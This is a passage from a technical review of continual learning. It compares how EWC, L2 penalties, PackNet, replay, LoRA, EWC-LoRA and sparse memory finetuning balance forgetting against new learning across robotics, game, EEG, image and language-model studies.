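Wołczyk and colleagues examined this more closely with eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A prepares an agent for C better than B does. Going directly from A to C gave an average forward transfer of 0.57, and going from B to C gave 0.06. An agent that learned A, then B, and remembered everything useful should therefore score about 0.57 on C. The actual averages were 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.19 for PackNet and 0.08 for EWC.

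In one of these sequences, the agent learned to close a window, press a handle and then unplug a peg. Fine-tuning reached 0.79 on the last task, almost the same as when the agent skipped the handle task (0.80). PackNet scored 0.11 and EWC 0.06. Fine-tuning did best in five of the eight sequences, PackNet in two and EWC in one. An agent can thus forget how to do a task while its weights remain a good starting point for a related one, and protecting performance on the old task does not guarantee a good starting point.

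### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

The constraints may not have caused all of this loss. Fine-tuning doesn't constrain the weights, yet its forward transfer also fell by 0.23 on the second pass. If the same decline affected the EWC agents, the penalty would account for only about 0.17 of their 0.40 drop. Full replay doesn't constrain the weights either, and it learned new tasks worst of all the methods. It kept all past experience and trained both networks on it. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that training the critic on old tasks interfered with its learning of the new one.

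The penalties may also have been stronger than was best for learning new tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 100,000 in powers of ten and chose those with the best final average success, a criterion that can favour retention over new learning. For the L2 penalty, they chose 100,000, the highest strength they tried.

Freezing does not account for all of the loss in PackNet's score. Its forward transfer was −0.49 on the first task, before it had frozen anything. The researchers had kept its gradients very small to stabilize training, which may have slowed learning. Without the first task, PackNet and fine-tuning have the same average, about 0.21.

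The way agents start each task is another cause. They empty their store of recent experience and take 10,000 random actions to collect new data. Wołczyk and colleagues let unprotected agents finish a task and then start the same one again as if it were new. Forward transfer averaged only 0.38, whether or not the agents received a new head. Keeping the old experience raised it to 0.58, and skipping the random actions raised it to 0.61.

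In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) tested whether better exploration would also help protected agents. At the start of each new task, the agent tried all its old heads, then collected the first 10,000 steps of data with the one that earned the most reward. The penalty and the network stayed the same.

| Method | Early exploration | 10 tasks: success | 10 tasks: transfer | 20 tasks: success | 20 tasks: transfer |
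|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Random actions | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| EWC | Best old head | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| PackNet | Random actions | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| PackNet | Best old head | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

Better exploration raised EWC's forward transfer on the 20 tasks by 0.42, taking it from worse than a fresh agent to much better than one. A network trained with a penalty can therefore have a negative score and still be able to learn. But better exploration also helped other methods, so the penalty may still hinder new learning. EWC's final success remained 0.11 below PackNet's.

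The 2022 study also shows that an agent can keep old skills and still learn new ones quickly. Its best method, a form of replay called behavioural cloning, stores a small set of situations from each old task, along with the actor's outputs, and trains the actor to keep producing those outputs. On ten tasks, forward transfer was 0.41 with cloning and 0.31 with fine-tuning. With cloning and better exploration, agents reached a final success of 0.87 on the 20 tasks and a forward transfer of 0.54, close to the 0.55 that a new estimate, which allowed for better exploration, gave as achievable. Constraining the actor's outputs on old situations evidently left it freer to learn than constraining its weights did, but the method requires storing old data.

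A constraint can also do far more harm in one network than in another. On 100 pairs of tasks, starting with the previous task's critic gave a forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the previous actor. When Wołczyk and colleagues froze all of that critic except its head, transfer fell to −1.29 and was negative for every pair. They also penalised changes to the critic in EWC, the L2 penalty and behavioural cloning. Very weak penalties made no difference, and stronger ones reduced success.

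### The same comparison in a video game

*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) compared most of the same methods in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only images of what is in front of it. Some sequences keep the goal the same but change the appearance of the enemies and surroundings. Others also change the goal, for example from attacking enemies to hiding from them. Each task lasts 200,000 steps and has its own head. The table gives forward transfer, averaged over ten seeds.

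| Method | New appearance, 4 tasks | New appearance, 8 tasks | New goals, 4 tasks | New goals, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| L2 penalty | −0.28 | 0.07 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| EWC | −0.41 | −0.55 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| MAS | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| PackNet | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.25 |

EWC again learned new tasks much more slowly than fine-tuning, and PackNet again came close to fine-tuning on most sequences. But EWC did worse than the L2 penalty on all four sequences, the reverse of the result in Continual World. So a more detailed importance estimate does not reliably reduce the loss of new learning. MAS learned new tasks almost as well as fine-tuning on two sequences, but it allowed more forgetting than the other two penalties (0.14 to 0.50).

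Two further results strengthen the case against the penalties. Tomilin and colleagues tried weaker ones and found that the agents forgot more without learning noticeably better. An agent with a penalty strength of zero would just be fine-tuned and would learn faster, so learning must improve only at strengths too low to give much protection. They also trained an unprotected agent on the same four games ten times in a row, and it learned them as well on the last round as on the first. A general decline in the agent's ability to learn, like the one fine-tuning seems to show in Continual World, is therefore unlikely to explain the lost learning here.

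Full replay also worked well on the two four-task sequences, with an average success of 0.89 on both, so its failure in Continual World does not generalize to all reinforcement learning.

### Recognising emotions in one person after another

Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, studied a sequence of people instead of tasks. They trained a small network to recognise emotions from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken while people watched film clips. The signals differ greatly from person to person, so the system has to keep adapting to new users. Penalties are attractive here because they don't require storing old recordings, which protects users' privacy.

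The experiments used two public datasets. DREAMER has recordings from 23 people, made with a portable 14-channel headset, and four classes of emotion. SEED has recordings from 15 people, with 62 channels and three classes. In each of five runs, the researchers trained the network on about 80% of the people, one after another, and kept the rest for testing. They compared fine-tuning with online EWC (γ = 0.9), synaptic intelligence (SI) and MAS.

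As the penalty strength λ rose, forgetting fell steadily, but so did the score on the person the network was learning. Average accuracy rose slightly at moderate strengths and then dropped. At the strengths Peire and colleagues chose for their main comparison, the results (%) were:

| Dataset | Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Zero-shot forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER | Fine-tuning | 29.7 | 51.9 | 2.6 |
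| | EWC | 34.9 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| | SI | 33.7 | 30.8 | 2.2 |
| | MAS | 33.2 | 39.7 | 1.8 |
| SEED | Fine-tuning | 52.4 | 29.9 | 15.1 |
| | EWC | 52.2 | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| | SI | 50.9 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | MAS | 50.1 | 20.9 | 16.0 |

EWC roughly halved forgetting on both datasets but raised final accuracy by only five points on DREAMER and not at all on SEED. Peire and colleagues explain that a network that learns less about each person also has less to forget. If the table's forgetting figures were measured at the end of the sequence, accuracy on each person just after training would have been roughly 79% for fine-tuning and 58% for EWC on DREAMER, and 80% and 65% on SEED. On SEED, EWC reduced new learning enough to cancel out the whole benefit of less forgetting.

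None of the penalties significantly improved zero-shot forward transfer. For EWC, the p-values were 0.69 on DREAMER and 0.18 on SEED. With five runs, a small improvement could easily have gone undetected. Zero-shot forward transfer covers only people the network has not yet trained on, so the drop in accuracy just after training is better evidence of lost plasticity.

Peire and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved for each person. Under all three penalties, the changes shrank sharply as importance accumulated and were small by the end of the sequence. The correlation between importance and weight change was significant in every case except EWC on SEED. But the researchers did not measure this for the fine-tuned network, whose weight changes might also have shrunk as it learned features that people share.

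Differences between people may account for part of the loss. Training on consecutive people's recordings often pushed the same weights in opposite directions, including weights that were important for both people. No single network could then fit everyone perfectly, even if it trained on all the recordings at once. The study did not include a network trained that way, so its results cannot separate the effect of this conflict from that of excessive rigidity.

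Peire and colleagues also argue that penalties make a network sensitive to the order in which it trains on people, because the first ones shape the weights before the penalty grows, but their results do not establish this. They trained on the same people in five different orders and tested on one unseen person. On DREAMER, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 with EWC and from 0.17 to 0.30 with fine-tuning. On SEED, the range was wider with EWC (0.32 to 0.59) than with fine-tuning (0.40 to 0.59), but five orders are too few to settle the question.

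### Looser grouping of new classes

Accuracy does not reveal how a network arranges what it has learned. In *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, Li and colleagues looked at the features in the last hidden layer, just before the head. In a well-trained classifier, examples of one class have similar features and lie close together, far from other classes. The researchers measured this with the ratio

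spread within classes / spread between classes,

where the top is the average squared distance of examples from the mean of their class, and the bottom is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. If two classes have means at −1 and 1 and their examples lie 0.5 from those means, the ratio is 0.25/1 = 0.25. If the examples lie 1 away, it is 1.

Li and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on 30 permuted MNIST tasks, with known task identity. They compared it with fresh networks trained on each task alone and with one network trained on all tasks together. With fine-tuning, the ratio mostly stayed near that of the fresh networks, but with EWC it kept rising and soon exceeded that of the jointly trained network. The EWC network therefore grouped the new classes more loosely than the jointly trained one did, so conflict between the tasks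 cannot fully explain the effect.

This fits the idea that EWC limits how well a network can reshape its features for a new task, but it does not show how much accuracy is lost. A network can classify every example correctly with loosely grouped features, as long as the head can still separate the groups. Li and colleagues also stopped training on a task as soon as accuracy reached a set threshold, so two networks could both reach it and still differ in how tightly they group the classes.

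The study shows accuracy only as a coloured grid, from which it is clear that EWC preserved the early tasks best, but it gives no figures for the new ones. The researchers repeated the geometric analysis with a different network and natural photographs but left out EWC, so its EWC result comes from one type of network and one artificial sequence. Looser features might make the next task harder or leave the network less robust to unusual images, but confirming this would require measuring those effects directly.

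### When all classes share one head

In class-incremental learning, penalties fail differently. The network usually learns the newest classes well but stops predicting the old ones. de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, argue that better estimates of curvature cannot solve this problem.

Their argument starts with what happens when all classes share one output head. Suppose a network trained on the digits 0 and 1 is then trained on an image of a 2, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.3 to "0" and 0.2 to "1". The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's score is the probability minus the target, so it is −0.5 for "2", 0.3 for "0" and 0.2 for "1". The training step raises the score for "2" and lowers the other two. Every image of a new digit lowers the old digits' scores in this way, and there are no images of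 old digits to raise them again.

The size and direction of this push depend on the image. A weight penalty depends only on the current weights, so it applies the same correction for every image. It can offset the average push but not the variation around it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the problem remains even if the penalty uses the full Fisher matrix instead of its diagonal.

The experiment used the first two tasks of split MNIST and a network small enough to compute the full matrix. Every method was trained to reach 90% accuracy on the second task after the same number of steps. The first task's loss rose less with the full matrix than with ordinary EWC. But the loss over all four digits fell and then rose again with all three methods (fine-tuning, EWC and the full matrix).

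The experiment supports their conclusion about curvature, but variation between images cannot be the whole explanation, because joint training also brings only the average gradient to zero and still solves the problem. A curvature penalty also lacks information about how old images would score against the new classes. By Bayes' rule, an exact record of the old task's loss as a function of the weights would provide this information, as long as the head included all the classes from the start. The curvature at the old weights is probably a poor substitute. After training on the old task, the network gives the new classes almost no probability on old images, so the loss is nearly flat in the directions that would later make it confuse old classes with new ones.

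De Haan and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks, tuning each method separately. For split CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they trained only the last layers on top of a frozen, pretrained network. The table gives final accuracy (%) when the task identity is known ("known") and in the class-incremental form ("shared head").

| Method | MNIST: known | MNIST: shared head | CIFAR-10: known | CIFAR-10: shared head | TinyImageNet: known | TinyImageNet: shared head |
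|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 97.2 | 19.8 | 95.5 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 99.2 | 20.2 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 4.8 |
| SI | 97.5 | 19.7 | 92.6 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control | 98.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Replay, 200 examples | 98.6 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 62.3 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

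With a shared head, none of the penalties beat fine-tuning by more than about 1.6 points. Online EWC predicted the newest classes for almost every input. A much stronger penalty would preserve performance on the old classes but prevent the network from learning new ones, as Smith and colleagues saw when they trained from random weights on split CIFAR-100. Tuning the penalty strength λ therefore mainly changes which classes the network gets wrong.

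Equilibrium Fisher Control, de Haan and colleagues' own method, turns the EWC penalty into a signal that acts on each unit's activity while the network processes an image, so the protection can differ from image to image. It did far better than the ordinary penalties on the two easier sequences, but worse than replay with only 200 stored examples. It also has to run the network many times for each training step, so it does not scale well to large networks.

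When the task identity was known, fine-tuning already reached 98.1% on split MNIST and 95.5% on split CIFAR-10. This left little forgetting to prevent, and ordinary EWC did not improve either result.

### Where the cost is large and where it is small

The table compares each method with fine-tuning in the same experiment, showing how much forgetting the method avoids and how much accuracy it loses on new tasks. New learning lost is the difference in accuracy or success just after training, and the EEG figures are the estimates from above. The table also includes two earlier experiments, one by Aljundi and colleagues on photographs and one by Ramakrishnan and colleagues on muscle signals.

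| Experiment | Method | Forgetting avoided (points) | New learning lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of photograph datasets | EWC | 8 | 2 |
| Muscle signals, 27 people, LSTM | EWC | 5 | 0 |
| Robot arm, 20 tasks, standard order | PackNet | 73 | −2 |
| | EWC | 71 | 16 |
| | L2 penalty | 71 | 33 |
| Robot arm, 10 tasks, random orders | PackNet | 71 | 7 |
| | EWC | 70 | 25 |
| EEG, DREAMER | EWC | 27 | 21 |
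| EEG, SEED | EWC | 16 | 15 |

On the photographs and the standard robot-arm sequence, EWC avoided about four points of forgetting for each point of new learning it lost. On the EEG recordings, it avoided only slightly more than one point for each point lost, so most of the apparent gain in stability came from learning less. The photograph experiment had two tasks, a large pretrained network and a separate head for each task. The EEG experiments had a small network, one shared head and many people whose recordings required conflicting changes to the network. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

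Wołczyk and colleagues tested the effect of separate heads on its own. When they replaced the separate heads with a single one and told the agent which task it faced, EWC's forward transfer fell by 0.27, from 0.02 to −0.25. Forward transfer fell by 0.16 for fine-tuning and 0.14 for PackNet. EWC also forgot more (0.14 instead of 0.03), even though they had retuned it for the shared head, with a penalty a tenth as strong. Separate heads therefore help EWC both keep old tasks and learn new ones.

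In the muscle-signal experiment, the penalty was weak enough that it did not reduce new learning, but it also did not prevent most of the forgetting. PackNet hardly reduced new learning when a small share of the network was enough for each task, as in the standard robot-arm sequence. It reduced new learning greatly when free weights ran short, as in the later CIFAR-100 tasks tested by Hung and colleagues.

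Accuracy just after training can also hide a reduced ability to learn from few examples. In the few-shot experiments by Inamdar and colleagues, networks trained with EWC matched the others on this measure but learned less from ten examples. The difference may never matter for a system that gets plenty of data on each new task, but it would for one that has to adapt to a new user within minutes.

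## Large pretrained models: the same constraints at scale

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and their developers could measure importance on the old task's own data. People who adapt a large pretrained model often cannot get the vast mixture of text or images it was trained on, so they have to estimate importance on substitute data, which may miss some of the abilities they want to keep. Memory also becomes a problem. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, and EWC's anchors and importances add another 28 GB.

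Replay remains common where old data are available. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes replay as widely used when developers continue pretraining on new text.

### EWC on all the weights of a language model

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used EWC while improving the Lithuanian of a language model with 2 billion weights. They trained it on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a collection of web pages. They computed the Fisher information on MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, in place of the original training data.

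Without EWC, the model's scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning were often lower than the original model's. EWC reduced this drop on all seven tests in English and improved the results on five of them in Lithuanian. The web text contained little mathematics, and the model kept its ability to solve school math problems only at λ above about 10⁶. Its Lithuanian answers became less fluent as λ rose beyond about 10⁹, and at 10¹² the model hardly changed.

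MMLU was also one of the seven tests, so the other six provide better evidence that the protection extended beyond the substitute data. The study did not compare EWC with other protection methods, and it used the same step size for every λ. A smaller step size might have prevented some of the forgetting without an EWC penalty.

### How low-rank adapters work

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

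W = W₀ + AB.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, A is m × r and B is r × n, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 16.8 million weights. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The correction AB can change every entry of the matrix, but not independently. At rank 1, if A is the column (1, 2) and B is the row (3, 4), the correction has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Changing B alone leaves the second row twice the first.

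One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the adapter does not change the model's outputs at first. After training, a developer can keep the adapter separate or add AB to W₀ permanently. Removing a separate adapter restores the original model exactly. An adapter left on for every input also changes the outputs on old tasks, so LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting.

### EWC-LoRA

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combine the two methods. EWC-LoRA trains one adapter per task and then merges it into the model:

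1. Set A to zero and B to random values, so that AB starts at zero.
2. Train A and B on the new task's loss plus (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(AB)ᵢ², summed over every entry of the product.
3. Compute the Fisher information from squared gradients with respect to the full matrix W, using the true labels.
4. Multiply the accumulated importance by 0.9 and add the new values, as in online EWC.
5. Add AB to W, then discard the adapter and the task's data.

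The frozen matrix is the anchor, and AB is exactly the change in the weights from it, so the method doesn't need another copy of the old weights. It does store one importance value for every weight in the matrices it adapts. In tests on a vision transformer, training used 24 GB of memory, compared with 18 GB for plain LoRA. On split CIFAR-100, the method added nine seconds to the roughly ten minutes of training per task.

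Penalising A and B separately would discourage harmless changes. Suppose the change to one weight is a × b, training has reached a = 2 and b = 0.5, and the weight's importance is 4. By the chain rule, a has an importance of 0.5² × 4 = 1 and b has an importance of 2² × 4 = 16. Moving to a = b = 1 leaves the product at 1, so the network computes the same outputs. With λ = 1, the separate penalties still add up to ½(1 × 1² + 16 × 0.5²) = 2.5, whereas a penalty on the change in the product would be zero.

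Zheng and colleagues compared several penalties on split CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. They define stability as 100% minus the average relative drop from each task's best accuracy. Plasticity is the accuracy on a task just after training on it, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on that task alone.

| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
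| None (plain LoRA) | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 |
| Equal importance for all weights | 83.0 | 92.3 | 94.6 |
| Fisher computed in advance and fixed | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Separate penalties on A and B | 86.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Penalty on the product (EWC-LoRA) | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

The uniform penalty raised stability about as much as it lowered plasticity, so final accuracy did not improve. EWC-LoRA raised stability more and lowered plasticity by less than one point. Part of its advantage may come from training the first task without any penalty, because its importance weights start at zero.

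For the same reason, EWC-LoRA protects the tasks in the sequence but not the abilities the model had before it. To protect those, a developer has to supply an initial importance estimate. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, computed one from substitute data before fine-tuning a Llama language model on mathematics. Their penalty balanced learning and forgetting better than methods that ignore curvature, and it needed only a small amount of substitute data. But the penalty acts on the two adapter matrices separately, and one of them starts at zero, so the other initially has no effect on the output. The other matrix's Fisher values are therefore zero, and the diagonal version of the penalty does not constrain it.

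### What EWC-LoRA costs on different data

Zheng and colleagues used λ = 10⁷ on four image sequences. DomainNet has 345 classes in styles ranging from photographs to sketches, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard models often misclassify.

| Sequence | Method | Final accuracy (%) | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | LoRA | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 |
| | EWC-LoRA | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
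| DomainNet, 5 tasks | LoRA | 69.8 | 81.3 | 97.9 |
| | EWC-LoRA | 73.5 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | LoRA | 64.9 | 78.6 | 99.6 |
| | EWC-LoRA | 72.9 | 95.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A, 10 tasks | LoRA | 40.0 | 85.6 | 97.6 |
| | EWC-LoRA | 59.9 | 89.5 | 92.8 |

The loss of plasticity ranged from 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 to 6.3 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R, a method with separate modules for each task reached 78.7%, well above EWC-LoRA. The ImageNet-A figures are inconsistent. Both methods should have the same reference, a model trained on a single task, but LoRA's three scores imply that this model averages less than 50%, while EWC-LoRA's imply more than 70%.

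As the penalty strength λ increased from 10 to 10¹⁰, stability rose and plasticity fell, with the best balance near 10⁷. The best λ again depended on how the Fisher was computed. With all labels and 500 examples, the best λ was 10⁵, and final accuracy rose slightly to 88.3%.

The decay factor had a smaller effect. When training on each task protected only the previous one (γ = 0), stability on CIFAR-100 was 91.8 and plasticity was 99.1. At γ = 0.3 they were 94.5 and 98.3, and at γ = 1 they were 94.5 and 97.7. In this single run, raising γ from 0.3 to 1 reduced plasticity slightly without improving stability.

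LoRA's rank also affects the balance between stability and plasticity, even without a penalty. On ImageNet-R, lowering plain LoRA's rank from 16 to 1 raised stability from 74.2 to 82.0 and lowered plasticity from 101.4 to 96.8, measured against a rank-10 reference. A comparison of penalties should therefore use the same rank throughout.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two language models on sequences of four text-classification tasks. EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% on T5-large and 63.1% on a Llama model with a billion weights. O-LoRA, which keeps different tasks' updates at right angles to each other, reached 75.0% and 60.0%.

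### Varying the strength on text

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report how learning and forgetting changed with λ. They used a rank-8 adapter to adapt GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million weights, to eight kinds of text in turn. Their EWC penalty acts on the adapter's weights rather than on the product. The table gives the change in perplexity relative to the pretrained model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so negative numbers are improvements.

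| Method | Each domain just after training | Earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| LoRA with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| GAIN | −17.3% | −13.4% |

The weakest penalty removed most of the damage to earlier domains and barely reduced new learning. Raising the penalty strength from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered performance on new domains by 6.8 points and improved it on old ones by 6.4. Replay with 16 stored sequences per domain beat the two stronger penalties on both old and new domains. GAIN, the researchers' own method, only rescales the model's existing features. It preserved performance on earlier domains nearly as well as replay but learned less about each new one.

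Yao and colleagues also tried a version of PackNet that adds a rank-1 adapter for each domain and then freezes it. Perplexity on earlier domains still rose by 4.1% because later adapters, which PackNet's masks would have switched off, stayed on when the model processed text from those domains.

### Image generators and brain scans

In diffusion models, the diagonal Fisher can miss most of the curvature. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* explains that when images are very noisy, the network mostly has to return a scaled copy of its input. The gradients from different images therefore point almost along the same line, and the Fisher matrix is close to one built from the average gradient alone. In a small digit generator, the largest eigenvalue was typically 10 to 100 times the next, and the relative error of the diagonal approximation was close to 1 at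 every noise level.

That error partly reflects the size of the matrix. For a network with a million weights, the matrix has a million diagonal entries and almost a trillion others, so even moderate correlations between weights produce a large error. The error does not measure how much a diagonal penalty would impair learning.

The rank-1 penalty was more useful when combined with replay of images the model itself had generated. The combination more than halved forgetting on ImageNet-1k compared with the baselines and nearly eliminated it on two simpler datasets. These results show that the penalty improves replay, but they don't show that it can replace replay.

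In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) compared EWC with freezing in a model pretrained on brain scans. They adapted the model in stages to scans of healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, development and psychiatric conditions, and finally tumours. After each stage, their own method, Graph-Blueprint Pruning, freezes the modules (components such as attention layers) with the largest products of activity and gradient.

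The table shows the quality of reconstructed scans as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). A rise of 10 dB means a tenfold drop in squared error. The researchers scored the brain alone, then again with the empty background included.

| Method | Forgetting, brain only | Forgetting, whole image | Score on tumour scans, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.93 | 4.83 | 24.45 |
| EWC | 10.20 | 3.22 | 19.26 |
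| Frozen modules | 0.03 | 2.04 | 22.75 |

With the background included, EWC forgot less than fine-tuning but learned the tumour scans much worse. Freezing modules reduced performance on the new scans by only 1.7 dB. On the brain alone, EWC forgot more than fine-tuning, which is not the usual trade-off. An unsuitable penalty strength or unstable training could explain this, so the result is weak evidence against a well-tuned EWC.

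The advantage of freezing also depended on the measure. On structural similarity, another measure of image quality, the frozen-module model averaged 0.810 at the end, below EWC at 0.835 and fine-tuning at 0.829. The study used only one order of domains, with the most different domain last.

### Do separate adapters learn less?

Giving each task its own adapter on a frozen model protects old tasks as PackNet does, by keeping their weights fixed, but new tasks don't use up a limited supply of free weights. Performance on old tasks cannot change, provided the system knows which adapter to load. Storage grows slowly with each task. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 494 million weights has about 9 million weights, so adapters for about 55 tasks take up as much space as a second copy of the model.

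The main question is whether such a small set of weights can learn as much as full fine-tuning. In an influential 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA learned less of the new material than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the language model's earlier abilities.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an extreme case of this pattern in BERT, an older language model. Over a sequence of tasks, full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points to forgetting and LoRA lost only 0.6, but full fine-tuning still had the higher final accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%. If the averages cover four tasks, accuracy just after training on each task was roughly 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA, so LoRA had learned much less and had little to forget.

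Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that Biderman and colleagues' result depends on comparing each method at a single learning rate, the one best for new learning. They varied the rate and tested the models at intermediate points in training. For every GPT-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same held for a Llama model with 7 billion weights trained on mathematics. When they compared the methods only at their best learning rates, they reproduced the earlier result.

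Full fine-tuning can thus also learn less and forget less if the developer lowers the learning rate. This finding applies when fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining, and the developer must measure forgetting to choose the right rate. Removable adapters still have the advantage of leaving the original model intact.

Learning rates can also distort comparisons that measure only how well methods learn a new task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning and LoRA at detecting unsafe prompts. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning reached 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. A later sweep on validation data showed that the fixed rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so tuning could close the whole gap.

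The AI company Thinking Machines advises using a learning rate about ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. According to its *LoRA primer*, LoRA also works better when applied to all the weight matrices than to the attention layers alone, even with the same number of trainable weights. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at small ranks.

LoRA may also learn a new task more slowly without ending up worse at it. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses simplified networks in which LoRA preserves more of the first task than full fine-tuning does, learns the second more slowly at first and reaches a similar final error on it. If the network's units have already specialised on the first task, LoRA reuses them and forgets as much as full fine-tuning.

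### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory finetuning limits each update to the parts of a model that the new material uses most. It relies on a memory layer, a large table from which the model looks up a few slots for each piece of text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. During fine-tuning, they freeze the rest of the model and update only the slots with the highest scores:

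score = share of this batch's lookups × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)],

where N is the number of background batches, which stand in for pretraining, and n is the number of those that used the slot. Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups and appears in nine background batches scores 0.092. One that receives 5% but appears in 900 scores only 0.005, so the method leaves it alone. Unlike PackNet, it does not freeze a slot permanently after a task, so later material can overwrite it.

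Lin and colleagues trained models on 1,000 facts, one after another, and then tested them on unrelated questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. The model with sparse memory also learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. Its advantage persisted when they varied the learning rate and other settings for all three methods. But that model had trained with the memory from the start and already had more factual knowledge before fine-tuning.

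*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights, trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions, and measured forgetting on trivia questions and Wikipedia text.

| Method | Medical questions (%) | Trivia questions (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
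| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |

Sparse memory preserved nearly everything but achieved less than half the gain of full fine-tuning. Each method used one learning rate, so full fine-tuning or LoRA with a lower rate might have come closer to sparse memory's balance between retention and new learning. The two studies suggest that memory slots can learn as much as ordinary weights when built into the model from the start, but that adding them later may limit new learning.

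### Whether size and pretraining remove the cost

Pretraining reduces how much protecting old tasks hinders learning a new one when the new task can use features the model already has. The most direct evidence is Smith and colleagues' work on the L2 penalty, although they also used a weaker penalty after pretraining. EWC-LoRA's results fit this too, as it loses little plasticity on CIFAR-100 and more on ImageNet-R, whose images look less like ordinary photographs.

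Size alone does not appear to prevent forgetting. Yao and colleagues trained models with LoRA on eight kinds of text and found that perplexity on earlier domains rose by 18% in a model with 774 million weights, 24% in one with 13 billion and 20% in one with 70 billion. These models had no protection against forgetting, so the results don't show whether a larger model loses less plasticity under a penalty. To test that, researchers would have to compare sizes within one model family, with the penalty tuned separately for each size.

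Pretraining may postpone some of the difficulty that protecting old tasks creates for learning new ones, judging by results on longer sequences. SD-LoRA uses separate adapters and is less stable than EWC-LoRA. On ImageNet-R, EWC-LoRA scored 76.4% to SD-LoRA's 74.9% when the classes were split into five tasks, but 70.2% to SD-LoRA's 72.3% when they were split into 20. Zheng and colleagues attribute SD-LoRA's strength on long sequences to its greater plasticity.

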